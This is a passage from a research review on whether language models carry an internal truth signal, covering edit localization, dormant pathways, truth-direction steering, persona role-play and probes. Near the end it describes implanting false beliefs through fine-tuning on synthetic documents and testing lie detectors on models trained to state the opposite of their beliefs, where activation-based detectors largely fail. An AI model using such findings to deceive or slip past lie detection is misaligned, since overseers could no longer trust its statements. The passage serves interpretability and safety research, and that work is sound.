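Later work has mostly confirmed that one can insert a fact almost anywhere in a model. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, trained three models on 1,000 facts, changing one location at a time. In LLaMA3-8B they tried 160 locations, covering attention and MLPs in every layer. Nearly all gave almost perfect success on the trained prompts, but results beyond those prompts varied much more. Edits in early layers carried over best to new phrasings, while edits in later layers did less damage to the model's other abilities.

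The most important reply to Hase and colleagues is that some methods of localization are better than others. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, distinguish the layers that look up a fact from those that turn it into an answer. They changed the sports that three models associated with certain athletes, by training either the lookup layers or the components that causal tracing and similar methods had identified. All the edits used prompts of the form "Fact: [athlete] plays the sport of". Three tests then showed how deep the changes went:

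- On multiple-choice questions, models with edited lookup layers gave the new sport more often than the other models, by over 40 percentage points.
- When the researchers retrained the models on half of the original facts, up to 63% of the other half came back after edits guided by causal tracing, but only about 20% after edits to the lookup layers.
- After edits guided by tracing, probes in the early layers could still identify the original sport almost perfectly. After edits to the lookup layers, they increasingly found the new one.

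The edits guided by tracing had mostly added a new answer while leaving the old fact in place, whereas the edits to the lookup layers had changed more of the fact itself. Because the researchers chose the lookup layers partly with probes, the probe result is less independent than the other two. The advantage of editing the lookup layers was also small when the researchers changed the sport of every athlete in one sport, and those layers were all MLPs, not attention heads. The same tests would still suit truthful heads, because even if editing a selected set and a random set made a model equally truthful, editing the selected set might produce a change that survives new question formats and is harder to undo.

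### Dormant pathways

An edit can also succeed by opening a route that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network that copies its input $x$ to its output through three hidden units:

$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3$$

Only the unit $h_3$ contributes to the output. The output does not depend on $h_1$, and $h_2$ is dormant, meaning that it could affect the output but is always zero.

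Suppose the input is 1, so $h = (1, 0, 1)$ and the output is 1. A researcher wants the network to behave as if the input were 5, for which $h = (5, 0, 5)$. Copying $h_3$ from the second run gives an output of 5. Copying only the component along the diagonal between $h_1$ and $h_2$ gives the same output. The two runs differ by $(2, 2, 0)$ in that direction, so the edited state is $(3, 2, 1)$ and the output is $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, although $h_3$ still has its old value. The edit uses the difference in $h_1$, which normally has no effect on the output, to change $h_2$, which normally stays at 0.

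They found something similar when GPT-2 Small had to complete "John gave a bottle of milk to" with the right name. Copying one MLP layer's whole activation from a sentence with the names in the other order didn't weaken the model's preference for the right name, but copying only a single direction, found by optimization, removed 46.7% of that preference. When they took out the part of the direction that the layer's output matrix maps to zero, the effect fell to 13.5%. A direction in the residual stream kept nearly all of its effect in the same test. They argue that rank-one edits to facts can also work through dormant pathways, which would explain why ROME succeeds in layers where a fact isn't stored.

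Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and regard such pathways as a normal part of how networks represent information. They note that the optimized direction changed the predicted name in at most 4.2% of cases, and they apply the test to the small network's own working unit, $h_3$. When they remove the part of that direction that doesn't affect the output, the output is 1.8 instead of 5, so the correct answer seems to fail the test. But the output is this low only because the remaining vector is shorter than length 1. Rescaling it to length 1 brings the output back to 5, but the same is true of the misleading diagonal, so the test can't distinguish the two in a network this small.

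Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, extended the concern to other methods. They showed that several common interventions, including ones based on a difference of averages, produce activations unlike those the model produces naturally. This is harmless when the difference has no effect on later layers, but it can also activate hidden pathways that make a false explanation look correct. When searching for a direction, they reduced the problem by adding a penalty that keeps the edited activations closer to natural ones. The penalty did not make the intervention less accurate in a seven-billion-parameter model.

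The exact problem in the small network is less likely in truthful heads, because a head's output matrix expands 128 numbers to 4,096 and so is unlikely to ignore any direction completely. But steering can push activations along a dormant direction even when no ignored direction is involved. Li and colleagues shifted each selected head by 15 standard deviations, much further than ordinary text would, and Wang and Veitch's training did not explicitly keep activations within their usual range. Repeating Wang and Veitch's comparison of random and selected heads with a penalty on unusual activations, like that of Grant and colleagues, would show whether this matters. If random heads still did as well as selected ones, unnatural activations could not explain the random heads' success. If only edits to the selected heads still worked, that would be some evidence that those edits use a signal the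 model already has.

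## Testing whether the model uses the signal

Steering can change a model's answers through a signal that normally plays no part in them. Harding's stricter conditions for representation require the model's ordinary answers to depend on the signal because of what it indicates. If a head's signal meets these conditions, changing only its reading from "false" to "true" should make the model accept the statement. The change should also work in contexts other than those used to find the signal, since truth matters as much for a statement about Spanish vocabulary as for one about cities.

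### Making a model accept false statements

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, report the strongest evidence for a signal of this kind. They tested LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters on simple statements about uncontroversial facts. In some of their datasets, true statements are the improbable ones:

| Dataset | Example | Correlation between truth and probability |
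| --- | --- | --- |
| Cities | The city of Baghdad is in China | 0.85 |
| Negated cities | The city of Baghdad is not in China | −0.63 |
| Spanish words | The Spanish word "silla" means "neighbor" | 0.95 |
| Negated Spanish words | The Spanish word "silla" does not mean "neighbor" | −0.89 |

The largest model assigned these probabilities to the statements. The correlation is negative for negated statements because the most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in" is France, which makes the statement false.

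Marks and Tegmark also trained probes on ordinary text that ended in either the most likely next token or the hundredth most likely. These probes learned to detect probable text. They classified the Spanish statements accurately, but did worse than chance on some datasets where probable statements tend to be false. Probes trained on comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" and the matching "smaller than" statements were over 95% accurate on the Spanish statements in the two larger models. Number comparisons and Spanish vocabulary share almost no content, so this accuracy is good evidence of a general signal.

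The signal was less general in smaller models. In LLaMA-2-13B, true and false "larger than" statements separated along one direction, and "smaller than" statements separated along the same direction but with true and false on opposite sides. A signal for whether the first number is larger would produce this pattern. In the 70-billion-parameter model, both kinds of statement separated the same way.

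To find where to intervene, Marks and Tegmark gave the models a prompt ending "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:" and patched in activations from the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago". In LLaMA-2-13B, three groups of activations affected the model's answer. One was at the city's name, and another was at the end of the prompt, where the activations already encoded the word "true" or "false". The third was at the last word of the statement and the full stop after it. Marks and Tegmark suspected that the third group stored the statement's truth, so they intervened there.

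The edits added a truth direction to false statements, or subtracted it from true ones, with the size set to the distance between the average false statement and the average true one. The directions came from one dataset, such as cities, and the test statements were about Spanish words. Let $D$ be the average probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE". For edits to false statements, the effect is

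$$\frac{D_{\text{false, edited}} - D_{\text{false}}}{D_{\text{true}} - D_{\text{false}}}$$

An effect of 1 means that the edit makes the model accept false statements as confidently as it normally accepts true ones. If $D$ is normally −0.6 for false statements and +0.6 for true ones, an edit that raises it to +0.42 for false statements has an effect of 0.85.

| Source of the direction | Method | 13B: false to true | 13B: true to false | 70B: false to true | 70B: true to false |
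| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cities | Probe weights | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Difference of averages | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and their negations | Probe weights | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and their negations | Difference of averages | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of averages | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

A direction found in statements about geography therefore reversed most of the model's true/false classifications of statements about vocabulary, at least as measured by average confidence, an effect that probing alone could not have shown.

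In LLaMA-2-13B, edits along the probe's weights had an effect of 0.13, while edits along the difference between the average true and false activations had an effect of 0.77. This suggests that later layers don't use the activations the way the probe does, even though the probe is accurate. For example, suppose that truth raises the first of two numbers in an activation by 1, while the topic raises or lowers both numbers together. The best classifier subtracts the second number from the first to cancel the topic, so its weights are (1, −1). The difference of averages is (1, 0). Adding either (0.5, −0.5) or (1, 0) to the activation of a false statement changes the classifier's output as much as making the statement true would. But if later layers use only the first number, adding (1, 0) has twice the effect on them.

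### What the edits leave open

The last row of the table is a problem because a direction from text that makes no factual claims had an effect of 0.70 on false statements in LLaMA-2-13B, close to the 0.77 for cities. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this may be because truth and probability almost coincide in the Spanish statements. They tested the edits only on those statements, so the results separate truth from probability less well than the probe results do. Repeating the edits on negated Spanish statements would help separate them. If the model's verdicts depended on how probable a statement looked, pushing towards "probable" should have no effect or the opposite effect on those statements, whereas pushing towards "true" should still work.

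The edits also changed only the words "TRUE" and "FALSE". Herrmann and Levinstein's umbrella test would be a stronger test because the model has to act on the changed belief. Marks and Tegmark also acknowledge that simple, uncontroversial statements can't separate truth from being commonly believed or easy to verify.

The most important limit for truthful heads is that the edits changed the residual stream, so the results don't show which heads wrote the signal. In the 70-billion-parameter model, patching found no summary at the end of Spanish statements, though it had found one for statements about cities. The edits still changed the model's verdicts on Spanish statements. Perhaps the model reads truth there but doesn't normally rely on it, or the edits opened a dormant pathway like those Makelov and colleagues described.

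### Four kinds of evidence about a head

Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, applied a stricter standard to single heads and small sets of heads. The standard has four steps:

1. **Necessity.** Removing the head damages one kind of task more than others.
2. **Decodability.** A probe can recover information about the task from the head's output.
3. **Repair in the same prompt.** After removing the head, the researcher puts its original output back at some of the token positions, and the answer recovers.
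4. **Transfer to another prompt.** The researcher copies the head's output from a prompt that asks for one operation into a prompt that asks for another, and the model carries out the first operation.

The third step restores a head's output at only some positions, which shows whether the model needs the head while it processes the question or while it generates the answer. Restoring the output at every position would not show this, because it would undo the damage by definition. Only the fourth step tests whether the head's output means the same thing in a new context.

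Quirke tested three models with seven or eight billion parameters on arithmetic, number comparisons, properties of digits, dates and clock times. The clearest case is clock arithmetic in Qwen2.5-7B, with questions about the time some hours before or after a given time.

Setting five selected heads to zero lowered the log probability of the correct answer by 1.875 nats, dividing its probability by about 6.5. The largest drop on any other kind of task was 0.486 nats, a factor of about 1.6. Probes on Qwen's selected heads also identified the kind of task in a prompt with 77% to 91% accuracy. For the most selective of the five heads, restoring its output at the prompt's tokens reversed 82% of the effect of removing it, while restoring it at the answer's tokens reversed only 6%. So the head's effect comes mostly from the prompt's tokens, where one would expect a signal for "add" or "subtract".

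The transfer test copied the head's output from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt. If the head carries "add", the copied output should make the model favour the addition answer. For example, when the subtraction prompt asks for the time three hours before 4:00, the model should favour 7:00 over 1:00. The log probability of the addition answer rose by 1.209 nats, which more than triples its probability.

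However, Quirke also copied the head's output between prompts that asked for the same operation. This raised the score of the source prompt's answer by 1.338 nats, though the effect should have been smaller because there was no new operation to transfer. The scores of impossible answers and answers in the wrong format also rose. The head seems to carry much of its prompt's general context rather than an instruction to add. This isn't very surprising, because the head is in the model's first layer, where heads receive little more than the words themselves.

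Heads in later layers did no better. A head in layer 25 of Mistral-7B passed the repair test on date questions, but copying its output changed the source answer's score by only 0.001. Quirke reports eight heads or sets of heads that passed the first three steps with repair at the prompt's tokens, but all eight failed the fourth.

None of these were truthful heads. Quirke chose them for their part in computations, and ran the transfer test with full controls on only about eight of the 15 model-task combinations, with 25 prompts per task. The test may also miss real signals. A vector already known to carry a comparison task raised Qwen's success rate from 26.7% to 80.0% when the prompt left the task open, but had no effect when the prompt asked for the opposite task. Quirke therefore doesn't treat the failures as proof that no transferable signal exists. Some heads do pass a similar test. When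 Feucht and colleagues copied the outputs of concept heads from a prompt in one language to a prompt in another, they changed which word the model translated.

### The same test for truthful heads

A researcher could run this test on Li and colleagues' 48 heads by copying their outputs at the last token of one statement into the last token of another. Suppose the receiving prompt is "Is the following true? Oslo is in Spain", to which the model normally answers "no". Different accounts of the heads predict different answers after the copying:

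| Source prompt | If the heads carry truth | If they carry the coming answer | If they carry whether the names go together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is the following true? Tokyo is in Japan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is the following false? Tokyo is in Japan | Yes | No | Yes |
| Is the following true? Tokyo is not in Peru | Yes | Yes | No |
| Is the following true? Tokyo is in Peru | No | No | No |

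The question has to come before the statement because information flows only forward. If the question came afterwards, the heads' outputs at the end of "Tokyo is in Japan" would be identical in the first two rows. The last row is equivalent to Quirke's same-operation control. If copying the heads' outputs from one false statement to another changed the score for "yes" as much as copying them from a true statement, the heads would be carrying general context, as the clock head does.

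The researcher should count how many answers change, because a small shift in probability shows only that the heads have some influence. The researcher should also compare the results with those from random sets that have the same number of heads in each layer. Optimized edits often worked as well at random heads as at selected ones. The comparison should be fairer with copied outputs, because they come from the model's own processing of ordinary sentences and were not trained to produce a particular answer.

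If copying the outputs of the 48 heads doesn't change the verdict, the result is ambiguous without a positive control, because the other heads would still be processing "Oslo is in Spain" and their outputs might outweigh those of the 48. Copying the whole residual stream at the same position would show whether any signal there can change the verdict. If this changes the verdict but copying the 48 heads' outputs doesn't, those heads aren't the main carriers of the signal, at least at that token.

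A follow-up question would test whether the change goes beyond the word "yes". After the model reads that Oslo is in Spain, researchers could ask it which phrasebook a visitor to Oslo should pack. It would normally choose Norwegian. If copying the heads' outputs made it choose Spanish, the heads would affect how the model uses the statement as well as whether it calls the statement true.

### A scholar from 1500

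Role-play can also test whether answers depend on a truth signal, because it changes what a model says without changing the facts. *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them* (Ghosh, November 2026) asked Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo models to take on the persona of a European scholar living in 1500. With the persona, the models affirmed 41% to 89% of the falsehoods that people believed at the time, compared with 3% to 6% without it. Truth probes also moved towards "true" on these statements.

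Removing the truth directions reduced the persona's effect on the answers by only 0% to 13%. For example, if a persona raised the share of affirmed falsehoods from 5% to 65%, a 13% reduction in that increase would still leave the share at about 57%. If the persona changed the answers by changing the truth signal, removing the signal should have removed most of the effect.

The output of a probe at the position where the model writes its answer correlated with the answer at 0.82 to 0.94, but the probe's direction accounted for only 1% to 18% of the persona's effect. From the correlation alone, the direction would have seemed an excellent candidate for the signal the model uses to answer. Ghosh found similar results when the models wrote full sentences and when a light form of fine-tuning was involved.

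Ghosh is fairly confident of the effect but less sure of the mechanism, and tested only linear probes. Other copies of the signal might remain after the removal, or later layers might compensate for the loss. The directions may also change with the persona. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* found that models encode the same trait, such as assertiveness, differently under different personas, and that probes work better under some personas than others. If models also encode truth differently under different personas, removing a direction found outside the role-play could miss part of the signal that the model uses within it.

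The result is consistent with the edits by Marks and Tegmark. Adding a truth direction can be enough to change a verdict, as they showed, even if a persona can change the verdict without it, as Ghosh showed. A model might also rely on the signal when it answers as an ordinary assistant but not when it answers in character. To test this, researchers could remove the same directions without the persona and check whether the model still rejects falsehoods.

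### Why the role-play studies seem to disagree

Ghosh's probes followed the persona. Sturgeon and colleagues, who had models play Darwin and other historical characters, concluded that role-play changes what a model says with little change inside. The two studies differ in several ways:

| | Ghosh | Sturgeon and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Personas | A European scholar in 1500 | Ten historical figures and five typical people of their eras |
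| Models | Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo | Mainly Llama 3.3 70B, with some tests on Qwen 3 8B |
| Behaviour | Whether the model affirms a falsehood of the period | Whether it defends the falsehood when challenged and reasons from it |
| Probe result | Readings move towards "true" | Readings stay much closer to "false" than those of accepted truths do |
| Test of use | Removing the truth directions | None |

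The behavioural results are compatible, because a model can affirm a falsehood and then withdraw it. Sturgeon and colleagues' models usually withdrew when challenged if they had been given ordinary fine-tuning on a character's voice. The wording of the challenge, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", may have encouraged this. Their model of Darwin gave up the luminiferous aether by saying "I confess I am no physicist", which Darwin could plausibly have said even if he believed in it. Their other test avoids this problem by asking a question whose answer depends on the claim. In that test, the fine-tuned models reasoned from the character's falsehoods 34.5% of the time, compared with 70% after the deeper character training and 82% for the broadly malicious model, which they tested on falsehoods of its own kind.

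Much of the apparent conflict over the probes probably arises because the studies measure movement differently. Sturgeon and colleagues report their main figure, the rise of 0.05, on the scale set by ordinary true and false statements. The persona mattered more when they compared falsehoods the character would have believed with those it would have rejected. Prompting produced a gap of 0.86 between the two, and fine-tuning produced a gap of 0.93, apparently in the probe's raw units.

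The gap between the scores of believed and rejected falsehoods can be large even if no statement looks true. If a prompt lowered the score of rejected falsehoods by 2.00 and that of believed ones by 1.14, the gap would be 0.86 even though both had moved towards "false". Sturgeon and colleagues describe something like this, with believed falsehoods "suppressed less". A probe can therefore separate the falsehoods a persona believes from those it rejects, and still show little change in what the model treats as true.

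Two further findings fit Ghosh's explanation. Sturgeon and colleagues trained a separate probe to tell the believed falsehoods from the rejected ones, and its direction was almost perpendicular to the truth direction. Ying and colleagues showed that an angle alone is weak evidence that two signals are separate. Still, a distinct signal for "this character would agree" could produce the answers in both studies. Sturgeon and colleagues also found that a statement's truth-probe score predicts whether the model will defend it, but Ghosh's results are a reason not to read this as cause and effect.

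Both studies are consistent with a model whose in-character answers mostly bypass the truth signal. In one, the signal moved but contributed little to the persona's answers, and in the other, the answers changed a great deal while the signal hardly moved. If a truth probe detects a truthful kind of speaker, as the truthful-persona hypothesis holds, we would expect a closer link between the probe's reading for the persona and the persona's answers.

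### Changing what the model accepts

A better test of whether heads track a model's assessment would change that assessment. Anthropic compared models that were given a false claim in their prompt with models fine-tuned on synthetic documents that asserted it. Under pressure, the prompted models abandoned the claim, while the fine-tuned ones kept it. After nearly 1,000 tokens of reasoning, one fine-tuned Qwen model still maintained that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F.

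Such a model would be useful for testing truthful heads because its assessment differs from the truth. If the training changed a head's reading for the false baking temperature from "false" to "true" but did not change its readings for unrelated falsehoods, the head would be tracking what the model accepts. The researcher could then replace the head's output with its output from before the training and see whether the model returned to 350°F when planning a recipe.

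Fine-tuning can change the truth direction as well as the readings along it, so the probe may need retraining. In Sturgeon and colleagues' malicious version of Llama 3.3 70B, the new truth direction had a cosine similarity of only about 0.58 with the old one. The new probe's training statements should leave out baking and anything else in the documents, because otherwise the label given to the false temperature would influence the probe's reading of it.

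### When probes and answers disagree

Outside role-play, a probe is sometimes right when the model's answer is wrong. For example, a model may answer "yes" with high confidence when asked whether the singer Sting is a police officer, while a probe on its activations indicates otherwise. Research from 2023 found that probes often outperformed the models' own answers because they were better calibrated on uncertain answers, without finding more answers that were both correct and confident. A probe's advantage therefore doesn't by itself show that the model knows the truth and fails to use it.

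Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.60 when a statement is true and 0.52 when it is false. It will answer "yes" every time, and if half the statements are true, it will be right half the time. A probe learns its own cutoff during training, so it could separate the same statements perfectly, but moving the model's cutoff to 0.56 would do the same. The probe would have found nothing that isn't already in the model's output. Marks and Tegmark made this kind of correction when they asked their models directly, choosing the cutoff so that half the statements counted as true. Accuracy rose by a few percentage points, but direct questions still did surprisingly badly, so calibration doesn't explain every gap between a probe's accuracy and the model's.

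The 2023 work also found cases where probes and direct questions succeeded on different inputs, and where combining them improved accuracy. In those cases, the probe detected information that the model's answers didn't fully reflect. Harding's test of correcting wrong readings could show whether the model was able to use that information.

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, UK AI Security Institute, June 2026) tested lie detectors on 13 models trained to say the opposite of their beliefs, which the researchers had verified in the models' written reasoning. Detectors based on activations or output probabilities had worked better on more capable models when 31 other models were told to lie, but they all did much worse on these 13. Only a judge that read the written reasoning remained strong, at 82% balanced accuracy, partly because the verification favoured beliefs that were readable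 there.
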